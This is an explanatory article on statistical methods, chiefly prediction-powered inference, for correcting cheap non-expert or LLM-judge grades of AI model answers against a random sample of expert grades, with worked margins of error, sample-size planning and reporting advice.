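Suppose Models A and B each give 2,000 answers and experts grade 200 from each. In a typical sample, the experts find 40 faulty answers per model, or 20%. Non-experts have flagged 46 of the same 200 answers for Model A and 38 for Model B, including false alarms. Their rate is therefore 3 points too high for Model A and 1 point too low for Model B. On the remaining answers, the non-experts flagged 23% for Model A and 19% for Model B. Subtracting 3 points from the first rate and adding 1 to the second gives 20% for both models.

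The sample that experts check has to be random. If they checked only the flagged answers, they would never see 24 of the 40 faulty answers in Model B's sample. They would correct the false alarms but not the misses, so Model B would look even better than before.

This design is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It combines a few reliable measurements with many predictions that are easier to obtain. In AI evaluation, these predictions usually come from an LLM judge. The method depends on the structure of the data and not on a particular kind of prediction, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains, so non-expert grades can replace the judge's.

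A later version lets researchers choose how much to rely on the cheap grades:

estimate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (non-experts' rate on the remaining answers − non-experts' rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation in the six steps, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the non-experts' grades. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the cheap grader is biased. The choice of λ affects only the estimate's precision.

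Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that the simple version is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction when both use the same random sample. Their formulas give the following 95% margins of error for Model A, with 200 expert grades and 1,800 other answers:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±12 points |
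| Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 | ±6.4 points |
| The 200 expert grades alone | ±5.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ (0.37) | ±5.0 points |

Two of the methods do worse than ignoring the non-experts, whose grades are so noisy that using them at full weight adds more error than it removes. With the best weight λ, the grades help only a little.

### How many answers experts need to grade

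Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a simple rule for planning the expert sample. Non-expert grades reduce the number of expert grades needed by about R², the squared correlation between the two sets of grades. Sensitivity, specificity and the fault rate determine R²:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True fault rate | Expert grades saved |
|---|---|---|---|
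| 60% | 86% | 35% | 23% |
| 60% | 86% | 20% | 19% |
| 40% | 86% | 20% | 7% |
| 60% | 86% | 2% | 3% |
| 90% | 95% | 20% | 67% |

Without non-experts, estimating a fault rate of 20% to within 5 points takes about 246 expert grades (1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.05²). Using the non-experts who graded Model A would reduce this to about 200. Non-experts with a good reference answer might reach the accuracy in the last row, which would reduce the number of expert grades to about 80. Writing reference answers also takes experts' time, but each one can be reused for every model that answers the question.

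Collecting non-expert grades may cost more than it saves. If an expert grade costs $20 and a non-expert grade costs 50 cents, avoiding 45 expert grades saves $900, but getting one non-expert grade for each of 2,000 answers costs $1,000. Using non-expert grades makes more sense when they already exist, as votes on a public website do, or when researchers also want to know what lay readers find clear.

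Comparing two models takes more expert grades than measuring one, because both estimates contain error. Measuring the difference between Models A and B to within 5 points takes about 430 expert grades per model, and an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point difference requires about 870. Having experts grade both models' answers to the same questions reduces these numbers, since some questions are hard for every model. If the two models' faults correlate at 0.5 across questions, this halves the number of grades needed when only experts grade.

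In simulations by Chen, Guo and Li, extra non-expert grades added little once there were 10 to 20 times as many of them as expert grades. The formulas were least reliable with fewer than about 25 expert grades.

Rare faults are the hardest case. The same paper includes a plan for a study of skin images, 1.8% of which show melanoma. Detecting a change of one percentage point would take 1,334 expert diagnoses without a predictive model and 1,296 with the best one, which is 3% fewer.

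Researchers can include more flagged answers in the expert sample if they record each answer's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes versions of the method for such samples. If 2% of answers are faulty, a random sample of 200 contains about four faulty ones. With the graders in the first row of the table, a sample of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers would contain about nine. That gives the experts more examples to learn from, but makes the estimated fault rate only slightly more precise.

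### What to report

Readers can judge a corrected score only if they know how the researchers calculated it. Fiedler gives a checklist for LLM judges, most of which applies equally to human non-experts:

- whether the scores are raw or corrected, and by which method
- how many expert grades each model received, and whether the models shared a correction
- sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals
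- a confidence interval for the difference between models, and the sources of error it includes

Readers can sometimes tell from the intervals for sensitivity and specificity that one model's faults are harder to see, but overlapping intervals don't prove that the faults are equally visible. In Fiedler's mathematics example, the judges seemed about equally good at grading both models, whose true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. Applying the same correction to both models still put one 6 to 9 points behind the other.

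Another useful figure is the effective sample size, the number of expert grades that would give an equally narrow interval on their own. For Model A it is about 240. Experts graded 200 answers, so the 2,000 non-expert grades added as much precision as about 40 more expert grades would have.

A study that uses human graders also needs to report how many people graded and how many answers each one graded. The standard formulas for a confidence interval assume independent grades, but if one strict person grades 200 answers, that person's strictness affects all of them. The interval will then be too narrow unless the researchers allow for this, for example by treating each grader's answers as a group.

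The two-stage design corrects non-experts' grades towards the experts' grades, so the result depends on who the experts are. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of AI responses about mental health, one expert gave a higher score than another in 52% of comparisons and a lower score in 15%. The paper argues that averaging scores that differ this systematically can produce a standard that no expert holds.

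An average of experts' grades may be good enough for comparing models if every expert grades the same number of answers from each model, but it is less suitable for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. If one cardiologist considers 10% of a model's answers dangerous and another considers 30% dangerous, reporting both figures is more informative than reporting the 20% average.
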